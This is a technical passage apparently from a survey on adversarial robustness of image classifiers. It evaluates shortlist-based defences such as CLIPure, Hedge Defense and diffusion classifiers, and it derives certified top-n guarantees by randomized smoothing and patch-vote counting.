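A more recent defence, *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), tries to protect CLIP, the model that Li and colleagues used as a selector. It adjusts the list of numbers that CLIP computes for an image before comparing that list with the class names. The paper reports 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the CLIPure-Cos version and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff.

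They have since added a correction. The adjustment follows a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient to differentiate through it. The software computes this only if the programmer switches on an option, and that option was off in the test, so the attack ran with incomplete gradients. Under Square, which needs no gradients, CLIPure-Cos kept only 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff did much better against Square, but an attack that used an approximate gradient reduced its accuracy to 0.1%.

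Zhang and colleagues point out a warning sign in the original results. On photographs of cars, CLIPure-Diff seemed more accurate at 4/255 than at 2/255, which they had attributed to randomness. Their table shows the same pattern for two more of the thirteen datasets. Across all thirteen, doubling the budget lowered average accuracy only from 64.0% to 63.3%.

The corrected paper still needs careful reading. The abstract keeps the old figures, and the end of the correction still calls CLIPure-Diff highly robust despite the 0.1%. The new comparison with two other defended versions of CLIP also looks wrong, because both have identical accuracy to CLIPure-Cos on unaltered images for all thirteen datasets, although the older table shows large differences. The test may have loaded the same network under three names.

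### The top-5-miss evaluation of 2019

*Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* is one of the few defence papers that ran exclusion attacks at all. Its defence takes 361 points in the neighbourhood of an image, including the image itself, runs the network on each and averages the outputs. The researchers attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8/255 and counted an attack as successful only if the correct class left the top five. These are the accuracies for the version that picks its points in random directions:

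| Attack | Top-5, no defence | Top-5, with defence | Top-1, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 91.1% | 71.9% |
| Single gradient step | 15.4% | 88.9% | 34.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.0% | 90.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepFool | 5.3% | 90.3% | 50.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30.0% | 90.5% | 32.1% |

The third column looks excellent for a selector. The averaging put the correct class back in the top five almost as often as without an attack, though often not in first place. (The paper's text says the defence stopped over 97% of successful attacks for all four methods, but its own table gives 95.7% for the single gradient step.)

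However, the researchers almost certainly didn't design the attacks to account for the defence. The paper names the unmodified network as the target and gives the attacker full knowledge of it. The number of successful adversarial images is also the same for both versions of the defence (4,520 for projected gradient descent), as one would expect if the researchers made one set of images and tried it on both. The results therefore show that averaging undoes attacks on the plain network, but they don't measure the averaged network's robust top-5 accuracy.

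An adaptive attack would be easy to set up. The average of many network outputs is as smooth as the outputs themselves, so the attacker can average gradients over the same kind of random points and follow the exclusion margin with $n = 5$. Each step takes 361 gradients, or 37 for a version of the defence that needs less computation and did nearly as well against the single-step attack.

### Direct evidence on diffusion classifiers

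There seems to be no published exclusion attack on a diffusion classifier that drops classes, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest evidence is in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), which proposes such a classifier as a defence. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on adversarial images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, their classifier drops the five classes with the highest errors after 50 noise levels, then chooses from the other five.

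The reported accuracy is 82.81% under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, which is larger than the usual 8/255. But AutoAttack targets the final prediction, and final accuracy alone doesn't measure how often the correct class was among the five the classifier dropped. AutoAttack is also a doubtful choice here. Croce and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for static defences, and the public ranking RobustBench excludes randomised models because standard attacks can give misleading estimates of their robustness.

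The second result in *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* is another reason for caution, because it shows one of the warning signs above, a much larger budget that barely helps the attacker. Accuracy was 86.05% with an L2 budget of 0.05 and only about three points lower with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, even though the L-infinity budget allows changes up to 55 times as large in L2 norm on a CIFAR-10 image.

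The paper also argues that a diffusion classifier resists attack without extra training. But when Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a classifier made from Stable Diffusion for the *CLIPure* comparison, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.8% to 0.0% at 8/255. The missing option doesn't undermine this result, because incomplete gradients make a classifier look stronger than it is. The extra training and a weaker attack may each explain part of the gap between 0.0% and 82.81%.

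Exclusion is a bigger concern when a separate model selects the shortlist than when the classifier selects its own, as this one does. In the *CLIPure* tests, AutoAttack cut the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ResNet-50, the selector that Li and colleagues used, from 59.7% to 0.0% at 4/255. That is top-1 accuracy, and the correct class may often have stayed in the top 20. Measuring how often would require only the public CLIP weights and an exclusion attack with $n = 20$, without running a diffusion model.

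## Scoring every class, lengthening the list or strengthening the selector

Scoring every class is the most complete repair, because an attack can't exclude the correct class when none are left out. Its main drawback is computing time.

### Scoring every class in one pass

A diffusion classifier that tests each of $K$ classes at $T$ noise levels has to run its model $K \times T$ times. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen and colleagues reduce this to $T$ runs with a modified model, which they use in their defence, the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

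An ordinary diffusion model takes a noisy image and one class, and predicts the noise with three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer to produce $K$ predictions, one for each class, or 30 numbers per pixel for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The earlier layers run only once per noise level, regardless of the number of classes.

After the usual training, the new model generated images as well as the original model but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its earlier layers no longer receive a class, so they compute the same features for every class, and its predictions for the ten classes were almost identical. Training the model directly to classify raised its test accuracy to 82.48%, but its accuracy under attack was 0%.

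Distillation worked better. The researchers trained the new model to reproduce the original model's prediction for each class on the same noisy image. This moves some of the computation from classification to training, because every noisy training image needs $K$ predictions from the original model, which would be 1,000 for ImageNet.

The complete defence also cleans the image before classifying it. In five small steps, it shifts the image by at most 8/255 to lower the diffusion model's error when the model receives no class at all. These are the results on 512 CIFAR-10 images:

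| Defence | Time per image | No attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier, no cleaning | 9.76 s | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Cleaning, then each class separately | 9.86 s | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% |
| Cleaning, then all classes in one pass | 1.43 s | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Network trained on L-infinity attacks | 0.01 s | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |

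The one-pass version cuts the time by about 85%. The paper says that robustness remains intact, but its table shows a loss of 4.4 points under L-infinity attack. The method in the first row has no shortlist, yet it fails on almost two thirds of the images. Scoring every class therefore keeps any class from being excluded, but it doesn't make the scores hard to attack.

One pass is also faster than scoring the classes on a very short list separately. Each class takes about 0.98 seconds here, so a shortlist of two would take about two seconds with the same cleaning step.

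### How far to trust the 75.67%

The lead over the adversarially trained network is about 24 of the 512 images. The attack on the cleaning step was also limited, because an exact gradient through that step requires second derivatives, and Chen and colleagues had enough memory to compute them only for a version with one cleaning step. On that version, the exact gradient lowered accuracy to 69.53%, and an approximation that treats the cleaning as leaving the image unchanged lowered it to 69.92%. This small difference is reassuring but doesn't establish that the approximation is good enough for five steps.

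The cleaning also relies on randomness, since each step uses one randomly chosen noise level. With an ordinary classifier after the cleaning step, accuracy under attack was 71.68%, but it was only 2.34% when the researchers averaged over all noise levels instead. They explain that the randomness smooths out the small regions where adversarial examples lie, and they report averaging the attack's gradients over 100 draws to account for it. A failing attack could produce the same gap. The gap is smaller in the complete defence, which scores each class separately (73.24% against 80.07%).

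Two other results look too good. One attack left accuracy at 90.04%, slightly above the accuracy without an attack, so it tested very little. The diffusion classifier without cleaning scored 93.55% both with and without StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The classifier may resist such changes, but someone should check that the attack worked.

Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test of the Robust Diffusion Classifier. Related defences that clean an image with a diffusion model and pass it to an ordinary classifier, such as DiffPure, have done badly in re-tests. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, reduced two of them to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The test used only 64 images in each of three trials, and the attack is designed to keep images visually similar, not to stay within a limit such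 as 8/255. The result therefore gives little evidence about the 75.67%, although a real attacker doesn't have to respect that limit either.

A re-test could follow *ADBM* (2024), which attacked DiffPure with full gradients and many random draws per step and checked that more steps or draws no longer helped the attack.

The evidence for larger numbers of classes is limited. On CIFAR-100, the defence kept 53.12% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network, but the test used only 128 images. The ImageNet test grouped some of the classes into nine broad classes and used the score of the first class in each group. The defence led by 58.40% to 56.64% on 256 images, a difference of four or five images. Neither test shows how well one pass would work with 1,000 separate classes.

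Classes can also be scored separately without diffusion models. *Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) trained ten small networks for CIFAR-10, each to distinguish one class from attacked images of the others. Together they kept 72.27% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.17% for a single robust network of roughly the same total size. Yin says the method doesn't scale easily to many classes. The attack used in the test raises each wrong class's score in turn, then keeps only the image with the highest wrong score. Because it ignores the correct class's score when choosing, it may discard an image that would have fooled the classifier, so the 72.27% may be too high.

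### Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues also involve every class, but they change the image instead of the model. Their method, Hedge Defense, is an addition to an ordinary classifier, which already scores all classes in one pass. When an image $x'$ arrives, the defence searches nearby for an image $u$ that makes the sum of the losses for all classes as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|u - x'\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} -\log f(u)_i$$

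The defence starts from a random point, takes 20 gradient steps and classifies the result. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the correct class's score change slowly around an image, while the score of a wrong class promoted by an attack changes quickly. Pushing against all the classes at once should therefore lower the wrong class's score the most.

This reasoning has a gap. With two classes, the sum is smallest when they tie and grows as either pulls ahead. Small steps would strengthen whichever class already leads, so only the random start or a large step could carry the image back across the boundary. The paper's two-class analysis avoids this problem because it uses raw scores without the softmax. With more classes, the steps can change the leader, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they favour the correct class.

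On the best CIFAR-10 network tested, Hedge Defense raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.16% to 72.66%. The gain shrank to about 2.5 points, from 66.15% to 68.61%, when an image counted as safe only if it survived all nine attacks in the paper. The attacked images were made without the defence in place. An appendix covers attacks designed to account for the defence and reports that the defence survived them.

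Croce and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they retested the defence on three adversarially trained networks. Against attacks that ignored the defence, it seemed to add between 2.9 and 9.1 points. They then included attacks that took the defence into account by approximating the gradient through its steps and averaging it over four random starts. With these included, the result ranged from 2 points worse than the network alone to 0.2 points better. The defence also made classification take 46 times as long.

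A recent comparison on CLIP is even less favourable to Hedge Defense. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, tested several defences on 16 collections of images. Against attacks with a budget of only 1/255, Hedge Defense averaged 11.0% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for CLIP alone. At 4/255, its accuracy was between 0% and 0.5%, depending on the type of images and the attack. It took about 187 milliseconds per image, while CLIP alone took 3.4.

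These attacks almost certainly did not account for Hedge Defense. The paper defines its standard attack on CLIP's own scores, and its adaptive attack targets only its own proposed method. The adaptive attack lowered that method's ImageNet accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, so one designed for Hedge Defense might lower its accuracy below 11.0%.

The poor result fits the theory behind the defence, which is that it works only when the network's correct class is already stable. CLIP has had no adversarial training. In the original tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using Hedge Defense also had 0% accuracy under projected gradient descent.

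### Choosing the length of the list

If scoring every class takes too much compute, a designer can keep a longer list of top classes instead. To choose $n$, they need the robust top-$n$ accuracy $R_n$ and the second stage's running time for several list lengths. They should run a separate exclusion attack for each length, because an attack aimed at the top three often leaves the correct class in fourth place.

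Suppose a selector ranks 1,000 classes and the second stage needs half a second per class, roughly the time for 50 evaluations in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The accuracies below are made up:

| n | $R_n$ | Second stage right when the correct class is listed | Accuracy of the whole defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 88% | 45.8% | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 61% | 85% | 51.9% | 5 s |
| 20 | 69% | 81% | 55.9% | 10 s |
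| 50 | 76% | 76% | 57.8% | 25 s |
| 100 | 80% | 72% | 57.6% | 50 s |
| 1,000 | 100% | 55% | 55.0% | 500 s |

If the application needs at least 55% accuracy, a list of five is too short whatever the second stage does, because $R_5$ is only 52%. A limit of 30 seconds per image rules out the last two rows. The designer then only has to test the complete defence with lists of 10, 20 and 50. The list of 10 doesn't reach 55%, and the choice between 20 and 50 depends on whether 1.9 points of accuracy are worth another 15 seconds per image.

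A better attack may lower the measured $R_n$, so a list length that only just meets the target is a bad choice. The designer should also choose $n$ on one set of images and report the accuracy on another. Otherwise the reported accuracy partly reflects luck in the images used to choose $n$.

Accuracy peaks at 50 in this example because each extra class is another wrong answer the second stage might give. An attacker can try the wrong classes one by one, as in Yin's test, and needs only one to succeed. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker would succeed for 8% of images with four wrong classes on the list, 32% with 19 and 63% with 49. Real attempts aren't independent, and classes further down the list usually look less like the image, so the risk should grow more slowly than this, though it still grows. A second stage that estimates its scores from a few random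 draws can also rank a wrong class first by chance.

Lengthening the list barely helps a selector that has no defence of its own. With the normalised loss and large budget that Zhang and colleagues used, the selector's $R_n$ can stay at zero until $n$ reaches $K$.

### Training a stronger selector

Adversarial training makes the selector itself harder to attack. For each training image, it looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on that altered image:

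$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x, y)} \; \max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log f_\theta(x')_y$$

This takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the network is in use. Such a selector takes 0.01 seconds per image in the comparison above, so it would add almost nothing to a diffusion classifier's running time.

The leading recipe, from 2023, adds many images generated by a diffusion model to the training data. It produced the network with 70.90% accuracy in the table near the start of this section. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, from 2026, still treats this recipe as the state of the art and builds on it by also training the classifier's internal features for an attacked image to resemble those computed by a frozen diffusion model. The paper reports consistent gains in accuracy, with and without attack, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so 70.90% is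 probably a little low for a network trained today.

These figures, like those on RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, count a prediction as correct only if the correct class ranks first. Results for longer lists are scarce. The top-five guarantee in *PatchGuard* covers only attacks confined to a small patch. Tursynbek and colleagues measured how large a change pushes the correct class out of an adversarially trained network's top five, but not how often it stays there when the change is limited to a fixed size.

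The network that most often ranks the correct class first may not be the one that most often keeps it on the shortlist. Suppose an attack on one network leaves the correct class, cicada, in second place with a probability of 0.08, behind a class with 0.90. On another network, cicada has 0.085 and ten other classes have 0.0915 each. The training loss is 2.53 for the first network and 2.47 for the second, so training favours the second. But the second network ranks cicada eleventh, so a shortlist of ten leaves it out.

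Top-1 accuracy can mislead in the same way. For example, one selector might rank the correct class first for 60 of 100 attacked images and well below tenth for the other 40, while another ranks it first for 50 and between second and tenth for 45. The first selector's top-1 accuracy is ten points higher, but with a shortlist of ten, the second keeps the correct class for 95 images instead of 60.

A designer could train for the list directly by using the exclusion margin $m_n$ in place of the usual loss:

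$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x, y)} \; \max_{x' \in B(x)} \big[c - m_n(x')\big]_+$$

Here $c$ is the margin by which the correct class should stay on the list. Since the second stage separates the cicada from a few similar insects, the network would only need to keep all of them above the other classes. Whether this would raise $R_n$ in practice is an open question.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the network with 70.90% accuracy under L-infinity attack was only 2.93% accurate under StAdv. A designer who expects attackers to use other kinds of change has to measure $R_n$ under those as well.

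### Merging the lists of several selectors

The second stage can score every class listed by either of two selectors. To exclude the correct class, the attacker then needs a single altered image that pushes it off both lists, making the larger of the two exclusion margins negative. Merging two lists of ten gives between 10 and 20 classes, so the second stage may take up to twice as long and have more wrong classes to choose from.

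Merging two selectors' lists helps more when the selectors fail on different images. Suppose exclusion attacks succeed against each selector separately on 30 of 100 images. If the failures are unrelated, both selectors will be vulnerable on about nine images, so the merged list will keep the correct class for at least about 91. If both selectors fail on the same 30 images, and one perturbation can fool both on each image, the merged list is no safer than either list alone.

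Selectors with similar architectures and training data are likely to share weaknesses. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks at 1/255 reduced three versions of CLIP to average accuracies between 0% and 6.6%, depending on the version and the type of images. They attacked each version separately and counted only its top prediction, so the results don't measure how well a merged list would hold up. But the results suggest that adding more undefended versions of CLIP would be a poor way to protect the one that Li and colleagues used.

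Attacks can also transfer unevenly, as Tursynbek and colleagues' universal perturbations did between VGG-16 and MobileNetV2. Low transfer doesn't prove that two selectors are safe together, because an adaptive attacker can use the gradients of both at once.

A better pair might combine one network trained against L-infinity changes with another trained against L2 changes. When Chen and colleagues tested two such networks, each beat the other by 15 to 18 points under the kind of attack it was trained on, though both failed almost completely against StAdv. The merged list is worth comparing with a single list of the same total length from the better selector, which is simpler and may keep the correct class just as often.

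The table matches the repairs to the situations they suit. The times come from CIFAR-10 unless it says otherwise.

| Repair | Number of classes | Compute available | Harm of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each class separately | About ten | About 10 s per image | High: best measured accuracy, but no independent re-test |
| Score all classes in one pass | Ten to 100; untested at 1,000 | About 1.4 s per image, plus training a new model | Moderate, or high after an independent re-test |
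| Hedge Defense | Any | 46 times the classifier's own time | Low at most: a re-test found almost no benefit |
| Lengthen the list | Hundreds or more | Enough for every added class | Moderate, if $R_n$ is well above the accuracy needed |
| Train a stronger selector | Up to 1,000 in published tests | Little per image, a lot for training | Moderate; high only if $R_n$ holds up under several kinds of attack |
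| Merge several lists | Hundreds or more | Several selectors and a longer list | Moderate; high only after a joint attack on all the selectors |

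## Proving that the correct class stays on the list

When an exclusion attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one image by proving that no perturbation within the budget can push the correct class off the list. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on the selector's robust top-n accuracy, $R_n$.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can produce such proofs for any classifier, because it turns the classifier into a voting system. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each one, and has the original classifier name one class per copy. It then ranks the classes by their share of the votes. The noise is Gaussian, so each value in the image shifts by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The vote share of class $i$ is

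$$p_i(x) = \Pr\big[c(x + \eta) = i\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A small perturbation can change these shares only slightly. If the perturbation has L2 length $r$, the noisy copies of the attacked image form a cloud centred a distance $r$ from the centre of the original cloud. When $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds overlap almost completely, so the classifier receives nearly the same mixture of images in both cases.

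The worst case for the correct class is that all the copies voting for it lie on the side facing away from the attacked image, behind a flat boundary. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, proves that no other arrangement is worse. A share of $p$ can therefore fall no lower than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of this function. In the same way, a share of $q$ can rise no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$.

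Suppose "cicada" gets 60% of the votes at a noise level of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.25 can lower its share to 40% at worst. It might then lose first place, but it can't drop to fourth, because three other classes would each need at least 40% too.

### A simple radius for a list of n classes

This argument works for any list length. If the correct class has fallen off a list of $n$, then $n$ other classes have at least its share. These $n + 1$ shares add up to at most 1, so the correct class's share is at most $1/(n+1)$. As long as its share stays above that level, it must be on the list. Setting the worst-case share equal to $1/(n+1)$ and solving for the length of the perturbation gives the certified radius:

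$$r_n = \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n+1}\right)\right]$$

No L2 perturbation shorter than $r_n$ can exclude the correct class. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula gives these radii:

| n | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.47 |

A longer list can protect a class that gets a minority of the votes. With 30% of them, the formula can't guarantee first place even without an attack, but it guarantees a place in the top five up to a radius of 0.22. The benefit shrinks as the list grows. Going from one class to five adds 0.48 to the radius whatever $p$ is, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.17. (The formula assumes a fixed length, but researchers have also applied smoothing to conformal prediction sets, whose length varies.)

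Doubling the noise $\sigma$ doubles the radius if the vote share $p$ stays the same. But the classifier makes more mistakes on noisier copies, which lowers $p$, so the radius may not grow.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the tester counts votes and uses a statistical lower bound. If 60.5% of 100,000 copies vote for "cicada", the tester can be 99.9% sure that the true share is at least about 60%. The certificate therefore has a small, known chance of being wrong. With only 1,000 copies, the lower bound drops to about 56%, and the radius for a list of five shrinks by about a tenth.

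The guarantee covers only the smoothed selector, which has to classify many copies every time it draws up a list. This undercuts the reason for having a fast selector. At 0.01 seconds per copy, 100,000 copies would take 1,000 seconds, about as long as the diffusion classifier of Li and colleagues takes to score every ImageNet class. In everyday use, a selector could classify fewer copies, but it would more often fail to determine which classes belong on the list.

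### The tight bound

The simple formula ignores how the other classes share the remaining votes. If 40% of the votes are spread over many classes, an attacker has to do more to lift several of them above the correct class. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, take this into account. Their radius $R$ is the solution of

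$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) = \min_{1 \le t \le n} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_t) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

$q_t$ is the sum of the $t$ smallest vote shares among the $n$ wrong classes with the most votes. The left side is the lowest share the correct class can fall to. On the right, the $t$ classes together can reach at most the value of $\Phi$, so the weakest of them can have at most $1/t$ of it. If the correct class has more than that, at least one of the $n$ competitors has not overtaken it. The formula uses the $t$ that gives the strongest guarantee.

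Suppose "cicada" has 60% of the votes, and the other five insects have 15%, 10%, 8%, 4% and 3%. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and exact shares, the two formulas give:

| n | Simple radius | Tight radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The extra information more than doubles the radius for first place but adds little to the radius for a list of three. With a list of five out of six classes, all five wrong classes have to overtake "cicada" to push it off the list, so how they divide the 40% makes no difference.

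"Tight" means that nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any perturbation longer than the radius, Jia and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same vote shares but drops the correct class from the list. The actual classifier may withstand much larger perturbations.

In practice, the tester also has to estimate the other shares. On ImageNet this requires 1,000 confidence bounds that must all hold at once, which makes each one looser. Jia and colleagues compared this approach with estimating only $p$ and treating the rest as one block of $1 - p$, which gives the simple formula again. For lists of three, estimating every share certified more images at small radii, and estimating only $p$ certified more at large ones.

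They tested networks that other researchers had trained for smoothing, with a noise level of 0.5 and 100,000 copies per image. These are the shares of images whose correct class provably stays on the list for any L2 perturbation shorter than 0.5:

| Images | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

If the ImageNet network served as a selector with a list of five, $R_5$ would be at least 62.8% at this budget.

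A budget of 0.5 is small but not trivial. Zhang and Wu's attack needed changes with an average length of 0.65 to fill an undefended ResNet-50's top five with the closest wrong classes. But an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of about 12 on an ImageNet photograph, so the 62.8% does not apply to most attacks at that budget.

### Guarantees for images without a label

Jia and colleagues compute the radius for the correct class, which the tester knows from the test set's labels. Leino and Fredrikson (2021) object in *Relaxing Local Robustness* that nobody knows the correct class of a new image. This doesn't affect estimates of $R_n$, which come from labelled images, but it matters to a user who wants a guarantee for a particular photograph.

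The obvious test, which requires the whole list to stay the same under every allowed perturbation, can fail even when the correct class never leaves the list. Suppose the correct class, "cicada", scores far above every other class, while "fly" and "dragonfly" are almost tied for second place. The list is stable with $n = 1$, but with $n = 2$ a tiny perturbation can swap "dragonfly" for "fly", so the longer list fails the test even though "cicada" stays on it.

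Leino and Fredrikson therefore accept an image if at least one of its lists, of any length up to $n$, can't change. They call this relaxed top-K robustness, where K is the maximum length, not the number of all classes. To check it, they need a number $L_{ji}$ that limits how fast the difference between the scores of classes $j$ and $i$ can change as the image changes. For a budget $\epsilon$, the list of the top $k$ classes is stable if

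$$\min_{j \in S_k(x),\; i \notin S_k(x)} \big[g_j(x) - g_i(x) - \epsilon L_{ji}\big] > 0$$

Every class on the list then leads every class off it by a margin too large for the attacker to close. If the condition fails for every $k$ up to $n$, the system gives no answer.

This check takes hardly longer than an ordinary classification and needs no noisy copies, so its guarantee has no sampling error. However, $L_{ji}$ comes from multiplying limits for each layer of the network, so it can greatly overstate how fast the scores change.

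Leino and Fredrikson trained networks to meet either the standard requirement, that the first class can't change, or the relaxed one. These are their results for an L2 budget of 0.141:

| Images | Stable list required | Certified, with the correct class on the list | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs, 10 classes) | First class only | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
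| CIFAR-100 | First class only | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) | First class only | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Up to five classes | 27.7% | 44.7% |

The third column also gives a lower bound on $R_n$. If the correct class is in a stable top three, for example, it must stay in the top five. The network trained on the relaxed requirement therefore has an $R_5$ of at least 36.0% on CIFAR-100.

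The true figure may be much higher, because the correct class can be safe even when no list is stable. Suppose the four highest scores are 5.0, 4.8, 4.6 and 4.4, the first belongs to the correct class, and the attacker can change the difference between any two scores by up to 0.5. Only two classes can overtake the correct one, so it stays in the top three. But the top one, top two and top three can all change, so the system refuses. A selector can pass on its first $n$ classes in such cases instead of refusing.

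The stable lists usually make sense. Many of the EuroSAT images labelled "highway" show a road through fields or near houses, and the certified list paired "highway" with "annual crop" or "residential buildings". On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified images had a list that fell within one of the dataset's 20 broader groups of related classes. However, this leaves the second stage with the hardest comparisons.

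The experiment is also relevant to whether designers should train a selector for the list directly. Of the CIFAR-100 images that the standard network rejected, the network trained on the relaxed requirement certified 5% with a single stable class. Relaxed training can therefore help certify the top class as well. However, the table measures each network only against its own requirement, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the training from that of an easier test.

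### Adversarial patches

An attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object can change some pixels completely but leaves the others unchanged. An L2 certificate with a radius of 0.5 is useless against such a patch, because changing a single pixel from black to white has an L2 length of 1.73.

Voting can help against patches too, if each vote depends on only a small part of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests one such defence, CostCert, on images of 224 × 224 pixels. CostCert runs its network on one vertical strip at a time, 19 pixels wide, and moves the strip across the image to collect 224 votes. A patch can influence only the votes from strips it overlaps, which is at most 50 votes for a patch 32 pixels wide.

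To certify an image, CostCert considers every possible position of the patch:

1. Discard all the votes that a patch in this position could influence. The remaining clean votes are beyond the attacker's control.
2. Work out how many extra votes it would take to lift $n$ wrong classes level with the correct class's clean votes.
3. Compare this cost with $\Delta$, the largest number of votes that a patch can influence.

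If $a_y$ is the number of clean votes for the correct class, and $a_{(i)}$ the number for the wrong class with the $i$-th most, the cost is

$$C_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; a_y - a_{(i)}\big)$$

The correct class provably stays in the top $n$ if $C_n > \Delta$ for every position.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with 17 votes: nine for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can influence three of them. At worst, all three are "panda" votes, which leaves six. The attacker would need four votes to bring both "dog" and "cat" up to six, but has only three, so "panda" stays in the top two.

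PatchGuard, whose top-five guarantee appeared earlier as a lower bound on $R_5$, compares the classes in pairs. "Dog" could overtake "panda" with three extra votes, and so could "cat". PatchGuard counts both as threats, although the attacker can't use the same three votes twice. It can therefore certify only that "panda" stays in the top three, which is always true when there are three classes.

The double counting gets worse with larger patches. A patch 96 pixels wide covers about 18% of the image and can influence 114 of the 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet photographs for which all 224 votes were correct, so at least 110 correct votes remain after an attack. The attacker can lift one wrong class to 110 votes but would need 220 to lift two, so CostCert certifies the top two for all of these images. In the pairwise comparison, each of the other 999 classes could overtake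 the correct one, so it certifies only that the correct class is among the top 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on ImageNet with the same underlying network. These are the shares of images with a certificate:

| n | CostCert, 1% patch | PatchGuard, 1% patch | CostCert, 3% patch | PatchGuard, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1% | 48.1% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 49.5% | 48.7% |
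| 3 | 63.2% | 61.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 69.6% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 58.3% |

PatchGuard is slightly better at proving that the correct class ranks first because it also masks suspicious parts of the image, though this lowers its accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. CostCert is better for lists of three or more, and its lead grows with longer lists and larger patches. For a 1% patch and a list of five, most of the improvement over PatchGuard's original 54.8% comes from the newer network, which alone raised PatchGuard to 66.5%. Better counting added another 3.1 points.

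The counting itself takes only 1,048 seconds for all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, but the network still has to classify 224 strips per image. The certificates cover one square patch of a known maximum size, but not several patches or a small change spread over the whole image, which could affect every strip.

### From the list to the answer

Proving that the correct class stays on the list doesn't prove that the final answer is correct, because the second stage also receives the attacked image. If an attacker can always make the second stage output a wrong class from the list, the defence has a robust accuracy of zero, even though the certificate for its selector is valid.

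A designer could certify the two stages separately. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 628 have a certificate for the list, and 500 have a certificate that the second stage would rank the correct class first among all $K$ classes. Between 128 and 500 images have both certificates, and for those the final answer is guaranteed to be correct. This approach can't prove that the shortlist helps, because the second stage alone is already certified to classify all 500 images correctly. To prove a benefit, the designer would have to show which wrong classes can never reach the list.

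The alternative is to smooth the whole pipeline. The system adds noise to the image, runs the selector and the second stage on the noisy copy, and records the final answer as one vote. It repeats this for many noisy copies and returns the class with the most votes. Smoothing treats everything between the noisy copy and the vote as a single function, and the proof holds for any function. The radius for the final answer is therefore the one for $n = 1$, even if the pipeline contains a shortlist of ten.

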